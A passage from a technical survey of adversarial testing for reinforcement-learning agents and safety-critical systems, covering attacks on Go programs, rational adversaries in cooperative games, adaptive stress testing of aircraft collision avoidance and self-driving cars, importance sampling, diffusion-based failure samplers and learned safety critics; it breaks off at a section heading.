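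The question of what a sensible opponent would do applies only to the commands, since wind, slippery floors and sensor drift have no goals. An ordinary operator has no reason to issue commands that make the robot fall, but an intruder might, so *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* treats the results as a security risk. It suggests that an attacker could watch the robot's stride in its video feed to time interference.

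But an intruder with that much control may not need such a subtle method. When Shi and colleagues gave their adversary information about the terrain, it steered the simulated robot to the edge of the stairs before making it fall.

### A Go strategy that people could learn

The cyclic attack on KataGo, in which the adversary captures a large ring of stones, easily passes the competence test. A novice beat the same adversary in two games, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website.

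Wang and colleagues tested whether the attack transfers by running the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, against two other strong Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on their team, also studied the adversary's games and then played the strategy without help from a computer.

| Attacker | Opponent | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Leela Zero | 8 of 132 (6.1%) |
| Adversary | ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 (3.5%) |
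| Human expert | JBXKata005 | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Human expert | Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | 6 of 9 (67%) |

JBXKata005, a modified version of KataGo, was then the strongest program available to play on the KGS Go server. In the one game that Pelrine lost to it, the capture still worked, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several programs.

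The human results show that several programs share the underlying mistake. The adversary's low win rates against programs other than KataGo mostly reflect how closely it had fitted its play to KataGo. Its search modeled every opponent as KataGo, so it kept predicting moves that the other programs didn't make, whereas a person can adapt the plan to whatever the opponent does. Testing only the adversary would therefore have made the attack look specific to KataGo. Even a 6.1% win rate is high for a player with a beginner's rating, since the best human players almost never beat these programs.

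The weakness also remained after the repairs, since Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries that still won with differently shaped rings. The passing attack is closer to a quirk because a single rule stopped it, although the rule only blocked the losing move and did not correct the network's wrong estimate of the score.

Any legal way of winning is sensible in a zero-sum game, so a sensible opponent would use either attack. But both must be rare in ordinary play, because enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. The cyclic failure is representative because it comes from a general error in judging whether ring-shaped groups are safe, even though few ordinary games would reveal it.

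### When the opponent is supposed to be a partner

In a cooperative game, the players share a reward, so an adversary can lower the victim's reward by wrecking the task. Suppose two people carrying a table through a house each choose to go left or right. They earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. The victim's partner can also drop the table, in which case both lose 1.

| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right | Partner drops the table |
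|---|---|---|---|
| Victim goes left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Victim goes right | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If two agents must carry a table together, an adversary rewarded for the victim's failure always drops it. The victim loses whatever it does, so we can't infer anything about its policy from the failure, and it can't learn anything either. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage and explains it with a similar game.

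Their remedy is to allow only rational adversaries. The adversary still minimises the victim's reward, but its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that the victim might have used:

minimise U(victim, adversary), where the adversary is a best response to some policy π′

Dropping the table is never a best response, so the rule excludes it. Going right is allowed because it is the best response to a partner who goes right. The rational adversary therefore goes right against a victim that always goes left, and the reward is 0. The victim can protect itself by choosing each side half the time, which guarantees an average reward of 0.5 with any rational partner.

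This rule is hard to enforce directly in a neural network. Lauffer and colleagues' method, Rational Policy Gradient, does it approximately by adding another learner, called the manipulator, which serves as the adversary's practice partner:

1. The adversary practises with the manipulator and updates its policy to increase their shared reward.
2. The updated adversary plays with the victim.
3. The manipulator changes its own policy so that the adversary's next update will make it do worse with the victim.

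The adversary learns to cooperate well with the manipulator, a partner whose habits clash with the victim's. It never trains to cause a failure. In the table example, the manipulator would go right until the adversary learned to do the same. The adversary also practices a little with the victim, so that it doesn't play badly merely because it has never played with such a partner. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator.

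In a test in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes in a small kitchen, the victim scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a rational adversary. The victim's policy relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, while the adversary had learned to go anticlockwise. This failure is avoidable, and it is plausible because a new human partner might easily go anticlockwise too.

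In another game, two players had to collect coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. The table shows the victims' average rewards. The last column is for an adversary that looks for a partner that another agent plays well with but the victim doesn't.

| How the victim trained | In training | With an unrestricted adversary | With a rational adversary | With a rational adversary seeking regret |
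|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against an unrestricted adversary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational adversary seeking regret | 0.93 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted adversary never collected coins, so every victim scored zero and the scores couldn't be used to compare them. Training against such an adversary was equally useless. Victims did score differently against the rational adversaries. One of these exposed almost no weakness in the self-play agent, but the regret-seeking version cut the agent's reward to 0.16, so, as in Go, the failure of one attack was poor evidence of robustness.

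Sabotage can also distort measurements of how different two strategies are. Some methods train agents to do well with copies of themselves and badly with each other, to try to find different ways to play. In the cooking game Overcooked, one such method produced agents that scored 240 with their own copies and 1.25 with each other. The agents were blocking the plate dispenser when paired with an agent that was not their copy, which made their strategies seem incompatible. With Rational Policy Gradient, the agents scored 240 in both cases.

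The rationality rule is still a weak filter. It only requires the adversary's behaviour to make sense for some possible partner, who may be unlike anyone the victim will meet, and in a zero-sum game it excludes nothing. In other games, it excludes deliberate saboteurs, who may exist.

### Searching for many different failures

A learned adversary usually converges on one way to win, which makes it hard to tell a single odd failure from a general weakness. Shi and colleagues found more varied failures by changing the adversary's reward, so that one adversary made the robot fall, another made its body hit a front leg, and a third overloaded a knee motor. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces MADRID, which searches for varied failures more systematically.

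The victim was TiZero, a program trained for 45 days to play simulated football with eleven players on each side. MADRID doesn't train an opponent. It looks for starting positions from which TiZero does worse than another program would. Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 reference programs for this comparison: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs built into the game. For each starting position θ, they estimated

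regret = V_θ(reference, TiZero) − V_θ(TiZero, TiZero)

where V_θ is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second team scores and 0 if neither does. Each attempt lasted 128 steps, and the researchers averaged four attempts for each position.

MADRID divides the field into 160 cells according to where the ball starts. For each reference program, it keeps the position with the highest regret in each cell. It repeatedly picks a stored position, moves the players and the ball slightly, and stores the new position if it has higher regret than the current one in its cell. Because each cell keeps its own position, the search can't fill its collection with variations on one failure.

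On random positions, TiZero was better than the reference programs on average. After the search, a nominally weaker program did better than TiZero in about 90% of the stored positions, and the reference programs scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. These positions were selected for their high regret, so the figures aren't failure rates for ordinary matches. Each position was attempted only four times, so some may have entered the collection partly by luck.

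TiZero's failures are easy to recognise. It passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles instead of passing to better-placed teammates, and sometimes scored own goals. Its defenders always sprinted and struggled to stop an opponent who moved slowly with the ball.

MADRID's regret scores already test competence, since each one compares TiZero with another program in the same position. The positions themselves may not be plausible, because MADRID can place players where they would never stand in a match. But a program that often passes to offside players has probably not learned the offside rule properly, and it could make that mistake from many starting positions. MADRID can reveal such a pattern because it searches a variety of positions.

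### Does adversarial training help with natural changes?

If adversarial failures share causes with ordinary ones, training against an adversary should also help with natural changes. Korkmaz (2023) argues in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* that it can instead make policies handle such changes worse. The study compared ordinary policies for Atari video games with policies from two adversarial training methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL. Both methods penalise the network if small pixel changes could alter its choice of action, rather than training a second agent.

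Korkmaz then altered the images in ways that required no knowledge of the policy, such as a slight blur, a change in brightness or a shift of a pixel or two. The table gives the share of the score that each policy lost, where 1 means a total collapse:

| Game and change | Ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist, brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 |
| Bank Heist, blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 |
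| Bank Heist, one-pixel shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pong, brightness and contrast | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pong, blur | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Pong, compression artefacts | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These results don't clearly favour ordinary training, because nearly every policy collapsed and the one large difference, for blur in Bank Heist, favours adversarial training. Varying the strength of the changes gives better evidence for ordinary training. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's value almost destroyed the performance of an adversarially trained policy but had a negligible effect on an ordinary one.

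Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial pixel changes mostly affect fine detail, while a change in brightness affects the whole image. A network trained to resist one may become more sensitive to the other. The blur results fit this explanation, since blur also affects fine detail. But compression artefacts affect fine detail too, and adversarial training didn't help with those. In its review of the earlier work, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the conclusion that these methods limit generalisation.

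The evidence on disturbance agents is more favourable. In RARL's original tests, training against disturbing forces helped when friction and mass changed. Lee and Lee's method, which limits the adversary, had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of masses on the double pendulum, though the benefit was smaller on the single pendulum. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reviews methods that train against an ensemble of disturbances, typically around ten, and reports that they also improve performance when friction and mass change. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) found signs that disturbing a simulated running robot's reward signal during training can even raise its reward in undisturbed tests, but this is only indirect evidence about adversaries that apply forces.

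These findings are compatible with Korkmaz's. An extra force on a robot can mimic an error in its mass or friction, whereas small changes to individual pixels have little in common with a brighter screen. What carries over from adversarial disturbances to natural ones depends on how similar their effects are.

Even with a suitable disturbance channel, a policy can specialise in the adversary it trained against, as the lunar lander trained by Leiva-Vélez and colleagues seems to have done. In a driving study, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), several existing methods did well against their own attacks but worse against adversaries not used in their training. The study's method was more robust across adversaries, and searching for varied failures narrowed the gap between its training and test results.

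### When the worst case matters

The importance of an adversarial failure depends on who or what might trigger it. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots that each work 5,000 hours a year, or 5 million hours in total. Ordinary slips cause a fall once in 10,000 hours, and an adversarial sequence of pushes and sensor errors that causes a fall occurs by chance once in 10 million hours. The company should expect 500 ordinary falls a year and one fall from the rare sequence every two years. If no one is likely to trigger the sequence deliberately, the company should work on the ordinary slips first, unless both kinds of fall have the same cause.

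An attacker who knows the sequence can cause the fall at any time, so how often it would happen naturally no longer matters. Knowledge of an attack can also spread quickly, as it did in Go, where people began to use a strategy that years of ordinary play hadn't revealed. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one.

This argument applies only if the attack is worth using. Wang and colleagues criticise a different attack on KataGo, which added two stones to the board, because anyone able to force moves on the program has easier ways to win. Similarly, a person who can falsify a robot's sensor readings or take over its commands may be able to stop it or drive it into a wall. Subtle attacks matter most when the attacker has limited access, as an opponent in a game does, or wants the failure to look like an accident.

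A developer needs to know how often natural disturbances occur and how often they coincide. *SafeFall* simulated falls with one to three causes, combined in proportion to how often those causes had occurred together in practice. Shi and colleagues set realistic limits on each disturbance but did not estimate how likely their adversary's sequences were, so their results can't be converted into a number of falls per year.

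## Can an adversary be made to find the likely failures?

A long sequence of disturbances can be extremely improbable even if each disturbance is realistic. To direct the adversary towards likely failures, the engineer can supply a *disturbance model*, which gives the probability of each disturbance in each state. The engineer can then reward the adversary for causing failures that are likely under the model.

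### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues call this approach adaptive stress testing. If x_t is the disturbance at step t and s_t is the state, the adversary tries to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), subject to the run ending in failure

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, not a product of probabilities, so Lee and colleagues take logarithms. The adversary's reward has three parts:

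- At each step before the end, it receives log p(x_t | s_t), which is lower for less likely disturbances.
- If the run ends in failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without failure, it pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failure.

If the bonus and the penalty are far enough apart, the adversary first learns to cause a failure and then looks for a more likely way to cause it. The miss distance helps early in training, because it distinguishes a near miss from an uneventful run. A severe failure earns no more than a mild one. RARL's adversary, by contrast, can use any disturbance up to its cap without being penalized.

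### An example with 25 pushes

Suppose a robot receives a sideways push at each of 25 steps. Each push is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, with positive numbers for pushes to the right. The robot falls if the pushes add up to 10 or more. Compared with 25 steps of complete calm, a sequence of pushes has a probability density of

exp(−½ · (x₁² + x₂² + … + x₂₅²))

| Sequence | Total push | Density relative to calm |
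|---|---|---|
| 25 pushes of 3 | 75 | exp(−112.5) |
| One push of 10 and 24 calm steps | 10 | exp(−50) |
| 25 pushes of 0.4 | 10 | exp(−2), or about 0.14 |

If an adversary can push with a force of up to 3 and gets more reward the further it pushes the robot, it finds the first sequence, which is the worst failure. Adaptive stress testing finds the last one, which is the most likely failure. The exponent depends on the squares of the pushes, so many small pushes are far more likely than one large push with the same total.

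The robot falls in about 2.3% of runs, because the sum of the 25 pushes has a standard deviation of 5 and a fall requires a sum at least two standard deviations above zero. This probability includes every sequence that causes a fall, whereas exp(−2) compares the densities of just two sequences. If a total of −10 or less also made the robot fall, the probability of failure would double to 4.6%, but the relative density of the most likely failure would still be exp(−2).

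The most likely failure isn't a typical failure either. In a typical fall, the pushes still vary irregularly from step to step, and the sequence has a relative density of around exp(−15). Each such sequence is much less likely than 25 equal pushes, but there are far more of these irregular sequences.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. The bound applies to each failure separately, not to their total probability. It also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and they warn that the search can get stuck at a local optimum.

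### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used the method to test prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. Lee and colleagues defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

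The adversary chose how the pilots flew, but the pilots always obeyed instructions to climb or descend, responding five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after later ones. For encounters between two aircraft, the probabilities of the pilots' manoeuvres came from a model built on radar records of US air traffic.

ACAS X came as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so the adversary couldn't observe the full state of the simulation. Instead, it chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and could return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. It searched for good seeds with a version of Monte Carlo tree search, the method that Go programs use.

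The adversary found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The 18% is the success rate of the search, not the failure rate of ACAS X, because the encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near collision and the adversary ran 2,000 simulations from each one. In ordinary simulations of almost 6 million encounters, near collisions occurred in about 0.017% with a later version of ACAS X and 0.022% with TCAS.

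Several of the failures had a recognisable cause. In some, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so one pilot started to climb from below the other aircraft. In some encounters between three aircraft, each received conflicting messages from the other two, and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about this defect and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which only one of the two systems failed. They ran both systems on the same seeds and rewarded the adversary for the difference. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed. When they reversed the search, they found 39 in which only TCAS failed. Like the ordinary simulations, these results suggest that ACAS X, the newer system, is safer, but the comparison is most useful for showing where it is weaker. For example, ACAS X waits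 longer before it warns pilots, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

### A pedestrian at a crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's sensors. The disturbance model assumed that pedestrians usually keep walking at the same speed in the same direction.

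The researchers compared tree search with an adversary that used a neural network. A reward closer to zero means the method found a more likely collision. The tree search left small, unnecessary sensor errors at every step, so the table also gives its reward with those errors removed.

| Scenario | Tree search: reward | Tree search: reward without sensor errors | Neural network: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
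| One pedestrian, starting near the road | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting further back | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | −161 | −104 | −52 |

The neural network found a more likely collision than tree search in every scenario. It needed between 800,000 and 1 million simulator steps, while Koren and colleagues report 1.85 million to 1.61 billion for tree search. However, they multiplied the average for a single tree search by 100 to represent the steps needed for confidence in the result. A single search in the second scenario took only about 18,500 steps to find a collision, so the neural network's advantage there was that it found a more likely one.

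In the first and third scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for walking towards the car. Only the second collision revealed a fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. Even when a failure is likely, then, we still need to test whether a competent driver could have avoided it. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but this requires a formal definition of blame.

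Adaptive stress testing is still in use. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) adopts the same formulation for maritime systems.

### Importance sampling

To estimate the probability of failure, an engineer can still use an adversary, but has to correct for its influence. *Importance sampling* does this by giving each run a weight:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

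Here p(x) is the density of the disturbances under the natural model, and q(x) is their density under the adversary. If the adversary makes a sequence 100 times as likely as it would naturally be, a failure from that sequence counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate from n runs is

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) · (sum of the weights of the runs that failed)

If the adversary in the 25-push example adds 0.4 to every random push, the robot falls in half of the runs, and a run with a total push of S has a weight of exp(2 − 0.4·S). A fall at S = 10 counts as 0.14 of a fall, and one at S = 15 as 0.018. The average weight of a fall is 0.0455, and because only half of the runs end in a fall, the estimate is half of this, which is the correct answer of 2.3%. About 230 runs are enough for a standard error of 10% of the true value, compared with about 4,300 without the adversary.

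The adversary has to behave randomly for this to work. If it always applied the same 25 pushes, its runs would give no information about other failures. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, therefore use a learned failure policy to build a substitute environment, then draw random runs from that environment and weight them by their natural likelihood.

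### When the adversary misses some failures

The estimate is correct on average only if the adversary sometimes produces every kind of failure that can occur naturally. Suppose the robot can fall to either side, but the adversary still adds 0.4 to every push. The true probability of failure is 4.6%. A fall to the left occurs only once in about 32,000 of these runs, so an engineer who makes 1,000 runs will probably see none and estimate 2.3%, half the true value. If a fall to the left does occur, its weight is at least 403, and the estimate jumps to more than 40%.

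Until that happens, the results show no sign of a problem, because the falls to the right give a steady, precise estimate, but only of the probability of falling to the right. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce rare outputs such as harmful text, calls this problem under-coverage. It can occur even when the sampling method makes the event much more common overall.

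An adversary can also spoil the estimate by changing too much at once. The weight of a run is a product of one factor per step, so small mismatches compound. If the adversary doubles the spread of every push instead of shifting it, the robot falls to the right in 16% of runs, seven times as often as normal. But the weights vary so much that reaching the same precision would take about 24 million runs, far more than with no adversary. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) describes this degeneration of the weights as a general obstacle in problems with many variables.

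### Learned failure predictors

Uesato and colleagues avoided long products of weights by letting their adversary choose only the starting conditions. Their failure predictor f(x) estimates the probability that an agent will fail from starting condition x. To estimate risk, they draw a condition from the ordinary distribution, accept it with probability √f(x), and run the agent only if they accept it. They weight each failure in proportion to 1/√f(x).

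For example, the agent runs from 10% of the starting poses with a predicted risk of 1%, and from 1% of those with a predicted risk of 0.01%. Choosing poses in direct proportion to their risk would rarely test the safer ones, which can still contribute many failures if they are common. Using the square root of the predicted risk gives the most precise estimate when the predictor is accurate. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the predicted risk f(x) is never zero where a failure is possible.

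Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the risk to within a factor of three, 95% of the time:

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The predictor gave much larger reductions when the aim was only to find one failure, with a median of 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. A search can stop at the first failure, but estimating risk requires examples of every important kind of failure.

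The method also helped the researchers choose between the 50 versions of the humanoid, most of which random testing couldn't rank. Using the predictor, they chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

Because the predictor learns from earlier versions of the agent, it may assign a low risk to new kinds of failure, and the estimate will then probably be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the predictor and using the estimate from those tests if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help with new failures that are too rare for random tests to find.

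### Dense reinforcement learning for vehicle testing

In traffic, an adversary has to act during the run, because most crashes depend on what other drivers do. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the cars around a self-driving vehicle to create dangerous situations. The surrounding cars normally follow a model of human driving, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a learned probability. The adversary intervenes rarely, which keeps the weights manageable.

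Suppose human drivers would cut in sharply at a certain moment once in 10,000 times, and the adversary makes them do it once in 100 times. A crash after the cut-in then has a weight of about 0.01. Steps in which every car follows the human model don't change the weight.

Crashes are rare in the training data, so Feng and colleagues remove the steps in which no manoeuvre by the surrounding cars could noticeably affect the risk of a crash, and join the remaining steps together. They call this dense learning. In a preliminary test, in which the adversary only had to cause crashes, it removed 99.3% of the steps. The adversary learned to cause crashes from the remaining steps, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

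For the main task, the reward penalises crashes with large weights, because these make the estimate less precise. An adversary that generates its own training data can therefore improve its reward by avoiding the crashes that are hardest to estimate. Feng and colleagues found that an adversary trained this way made the vehicle look safer than it was, so they collected the training data with a fixed policy that made a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time at the critical moments.

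Each test of the method covered 400 metres of a simulated two-lane motorway. The surrounding cars caused a crash in 0.32% of tests, about 20,000 times the natural rate. After weighting, the rate of each type of crash matched that from ordinary simulation, within the precision of the tests. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests with ordinary simulation and an average of 91,000 with the adversary.

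Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks while it received data about simulated traffic. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million without the adversary. Because the researchers had simplified the model of human driving to make the demonstration practical, the results show how much testing the method can save but not how often the car would crash on public roads.

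### Sampling the whole range of failures

Recent methods try to reproduce the *failure distribution*, which contains every failure in proportion to its natural probability:

p(x | failure) = p(x) / P(failure), for every x that causes a failure

Samples from the distribution of failures show an engineer what typical failures look like and which kinds are most common, while adaptive stress testing searches only for the single most likely failure.

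Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, use a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a sample in many small steps. They train it in stages:

1. Draw disturbances from the natural model and measure how close each run comes to failure.
2. Train the diffusion model to produce disturbances that lead to a requested closeness to failure.
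3. Ask it for runs closer to failure, simulate them and add them to the data.
4. Train it again on the runs closest to failure, and repeat until enough of its runs fail.

To check the results, they also collected 1,000 natural failures for each problem by random simulation. For a lunar lander, this took 2 billion simulated landings and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. They could then measure density, which is high if the generated failures resemble common natural ones, and coverage, which is the share of natural failures with a generated failure nearby.

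| Problem | Method | Runs that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion model | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | Diffusion model | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | Cross-entropy method | 42% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.16 | 0.002 |

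The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the runs closest to failure, found no failures on the lunar lander. Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail more often than the diffusion model did, but the failures it found resembled only 3% of the natural ones. An adversary's success rate is therefore a poor guide to what share of the natural failures it has found.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to a car at a junction, with random starting positions and sensor errors. When the other vehicle came from the same road as the car, random simulation produced 1,028 collisions in 707 million runs. The diffusion model produced a collision in 21% of its runs and covered 80% of the natural failures. But when the other vehicle came from the west, fewer than 1% of the model's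 runs ended in a collision, and it covered 43% of the natural failures.

*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trained a separate model for each direction because collisions with vehicles from the north, which are much more common than the others, quickly dominated the training data. A combined model could therefore have neglected the rarer types.

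Sampled failures alone don't give the total probability of failure. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) estimates it with several normalizing flows, which are neural networks that can calculate the density of each sample they produce, so the engineer can calculate the importance weights. The flows repel each other so that they don't all settle on the same kind of failure, and the method continues to explore elsewhere. It gave accurate estimates of very small probabilities on test problems with several separate kinds of failure.

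All these coverage checks depend on problems where the answer is already known or random simulation can find enough failures. When a system fails too rarely for random simulation, an engineer can't directly measure what a sampler has missed.

### When the disturbance model is wrong

Every method in this section inherits the errors of its disturbance model. In the 25-push example, if the true standard deviation of the pushes is 1.2 instead of the assumed 1, the probability of a fall to the right is 4.8%, not 2.3%. If the standard deviation is 1 but each push has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the probability is about 12%. In both cases, importance sampling with the original model would still give 2.3%, and more runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

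Errors matter even more for rarer failures. If the robot fell only at a total of 25 or more, the original model would give a probability of one in 3.5 million. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the probability would be about one in 65,000, or 54 times as high. The safest systems therefore need the most accurate models of rare disturbances, for which there is usually the least data.

The studies show different ways a model can be wrong. Lee and colleagues found near collisions in which a pilot suddenly flew towards another aircraft, but these are even rarer in reality than in their model because real pilots get an early warning of nearby traffic, which the simulator left out. Koren and colleagues used a pedestrian model that ignored how people react to an approaching car. Wang and colleagues chose the size of their sensor errors to produce a reasonable number of failures, so their collision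 rates don't describe any real sensor.

Feng and colleagues based their main traffic model on large datasets of real driving, which is a better foundation. But they varied only the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, so the estimates don't cover dangers such as bad weather.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) provides a statistical guarantee for estimates from a limited number of samples, but such a guarantee covers sampling error, not errors in the assumed probabilities.

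An engineer can at least check how much the answer depends on the model. The weights include the natural density p(x) explicitly, so the engineer can reuse the same runs to get estimates under several plausible models, provided the adversary has covered the failures that matter under each one. If the estimates differ widely, measuring real disturbances will help more than running more tests.

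## What does a safety critic learn from adversarial failures?

A disturbance model can help an engineer estimate how often a system will fail, but a running system also needs a warning when failure is close. A safety critic provides this by estimating, from the current state and the next action, whether failure will follow. It needs to learn from examples of failure, which a good policy rarely produces. For the simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested, 100,000 ordinary episodes would have about a 40% chance of containing no falls.

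The critic needs examples of both failures and near-failures from which the robot recovered, because it has to learn where recovery stops being possible. An adversary produces both by repeatedly driving the robot towards failure. But the critic then learns what is dangerous with that adversary present, which may differ from what is dangerous in deployment.

### The safety game

Control engineers treat safety as a zero-sum game that is separate from the robot's task. They define a safety margin g(s), which is positive while the system is safe and zero or negative once it has failed. For a car, the margin could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state is the smallest margin the system will ever reach if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

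V(s) = min{ g(s), max over u of min over d of V(s′) }

Here u is the control, d is the disturbance and s′ is the next state. The value is the smaller of the present margin and the best next-state value the controller can secure against the worst disturbance. Because the value is a minimum, safe steps can't offset a failure, whereas RARL adds up rewards, so a long walk can make up for a fall at the end.

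Suppose a robot is 3 steps from an edge and moves 1 step away each turn, but a gust may also push it 2 steps towards the edge. The margin is the number of steps to the edge. If a gust comes every turn, the margin goes from 3 to 2, 1 and then 0, so the state has a value of 0 and is unsafe. If no gusts come, the margin never drops below 3.

The exact method computes V at every point on a grid of states. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits the method to about five or six variables. An accurate model of a walking robot needs 30 to 50, so engineers use a neural network to approximate V instead.

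### Training the critic

*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains three networks together: a safety controller, an adversary and a critic Q(s, u, d), which estimates the value of applying control u under disturbance d in state s.

```
train a safety controller without disturbances
train an adversary against that controller
repeat for each round:
    for each episode:
        draw a starting state, and an adversary from the leaderboard
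        run the episode and store every step with its safety margin
        repeat several times:
            update the critic towards its target
            update the newest adversary to lower the critic's estimate
            every few updates, update the controller to raise it
    test the newest controller and adversary against earlier ones
    keep the best of each on a leaderboard
```

The critic's target is a discounted version of the recursion:

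target = (1 − γ)·g(s′) + γ·min{ g(s′), Q(s′, u′, d′) }

Here u′ and d′ are the actions the current controller and the newest adversary would choose next. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. *MAGICS* (2024) interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the game ends immediately, in which case only the present margin counts.

Joint training can be unstable, so the adversary is set to learn faster than the controller. The leaderboard keeps the controller from overfitting to the latest adversary. *MAGICS* proves that a variant of this training converges locally. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses that variant to train safety filters for robots that compete in a simulated touchdown game.

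A *safety filter* uses the critic while the robot works. A separate task policy proposes each action, and the filter applies a simple rule:

- If the estimated value is at least ε, the robot carries out the proposed action.
- Otherwise, the safety controller takes over.

The threshold ε is usually slightly above zero to allow for errors in the estimate. The task policy doesn't need to account for safety, so one filter can work for many tasks.

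### A race car with a known answer

Hsu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute a reference solution on a grid. The grid stored about 91 million values, over 1,000 times the number of parameters in the critic.

The critic wrongly labelled states as safe at a rate of 1.4% and as unsafe at a rate of 20.4%, so most of its errors were false alarms. The learned adversary also did not always find the worst disturbance, and 12% of the states where that disturbance makes the safety controller fail appeared safe in simulated runs against the adversary.

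The researchers then compared three filters on 395 starting states where the task policy alone would fail but the safety controller would not. Throughout the comparison, they applied the worst-case disturbance from the grid solution to the car.

| The filter accepts an action if | Safe runs |
|---|---|
| The critic's value is above zero | 94% |
| A simulated run against the learned adversary stays safe | 99% |
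| No permitted disturbance can cause a failure in the next 50 steps | 100% |

The third filter doesn't rely on the learned adversary. It calculates a region containing every state the permitted disturbances could lead to, then checks whether that region touches an obstacle. This guarantees safety within the model, but the filter intervenes more often. Raising the critic's threshold to 0.05 also produced 100% safe runs with a similar number of interventions, but that threshold doesn't guarantee safety, and an engineer would have to tune it by hand.

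### The gameplay filter

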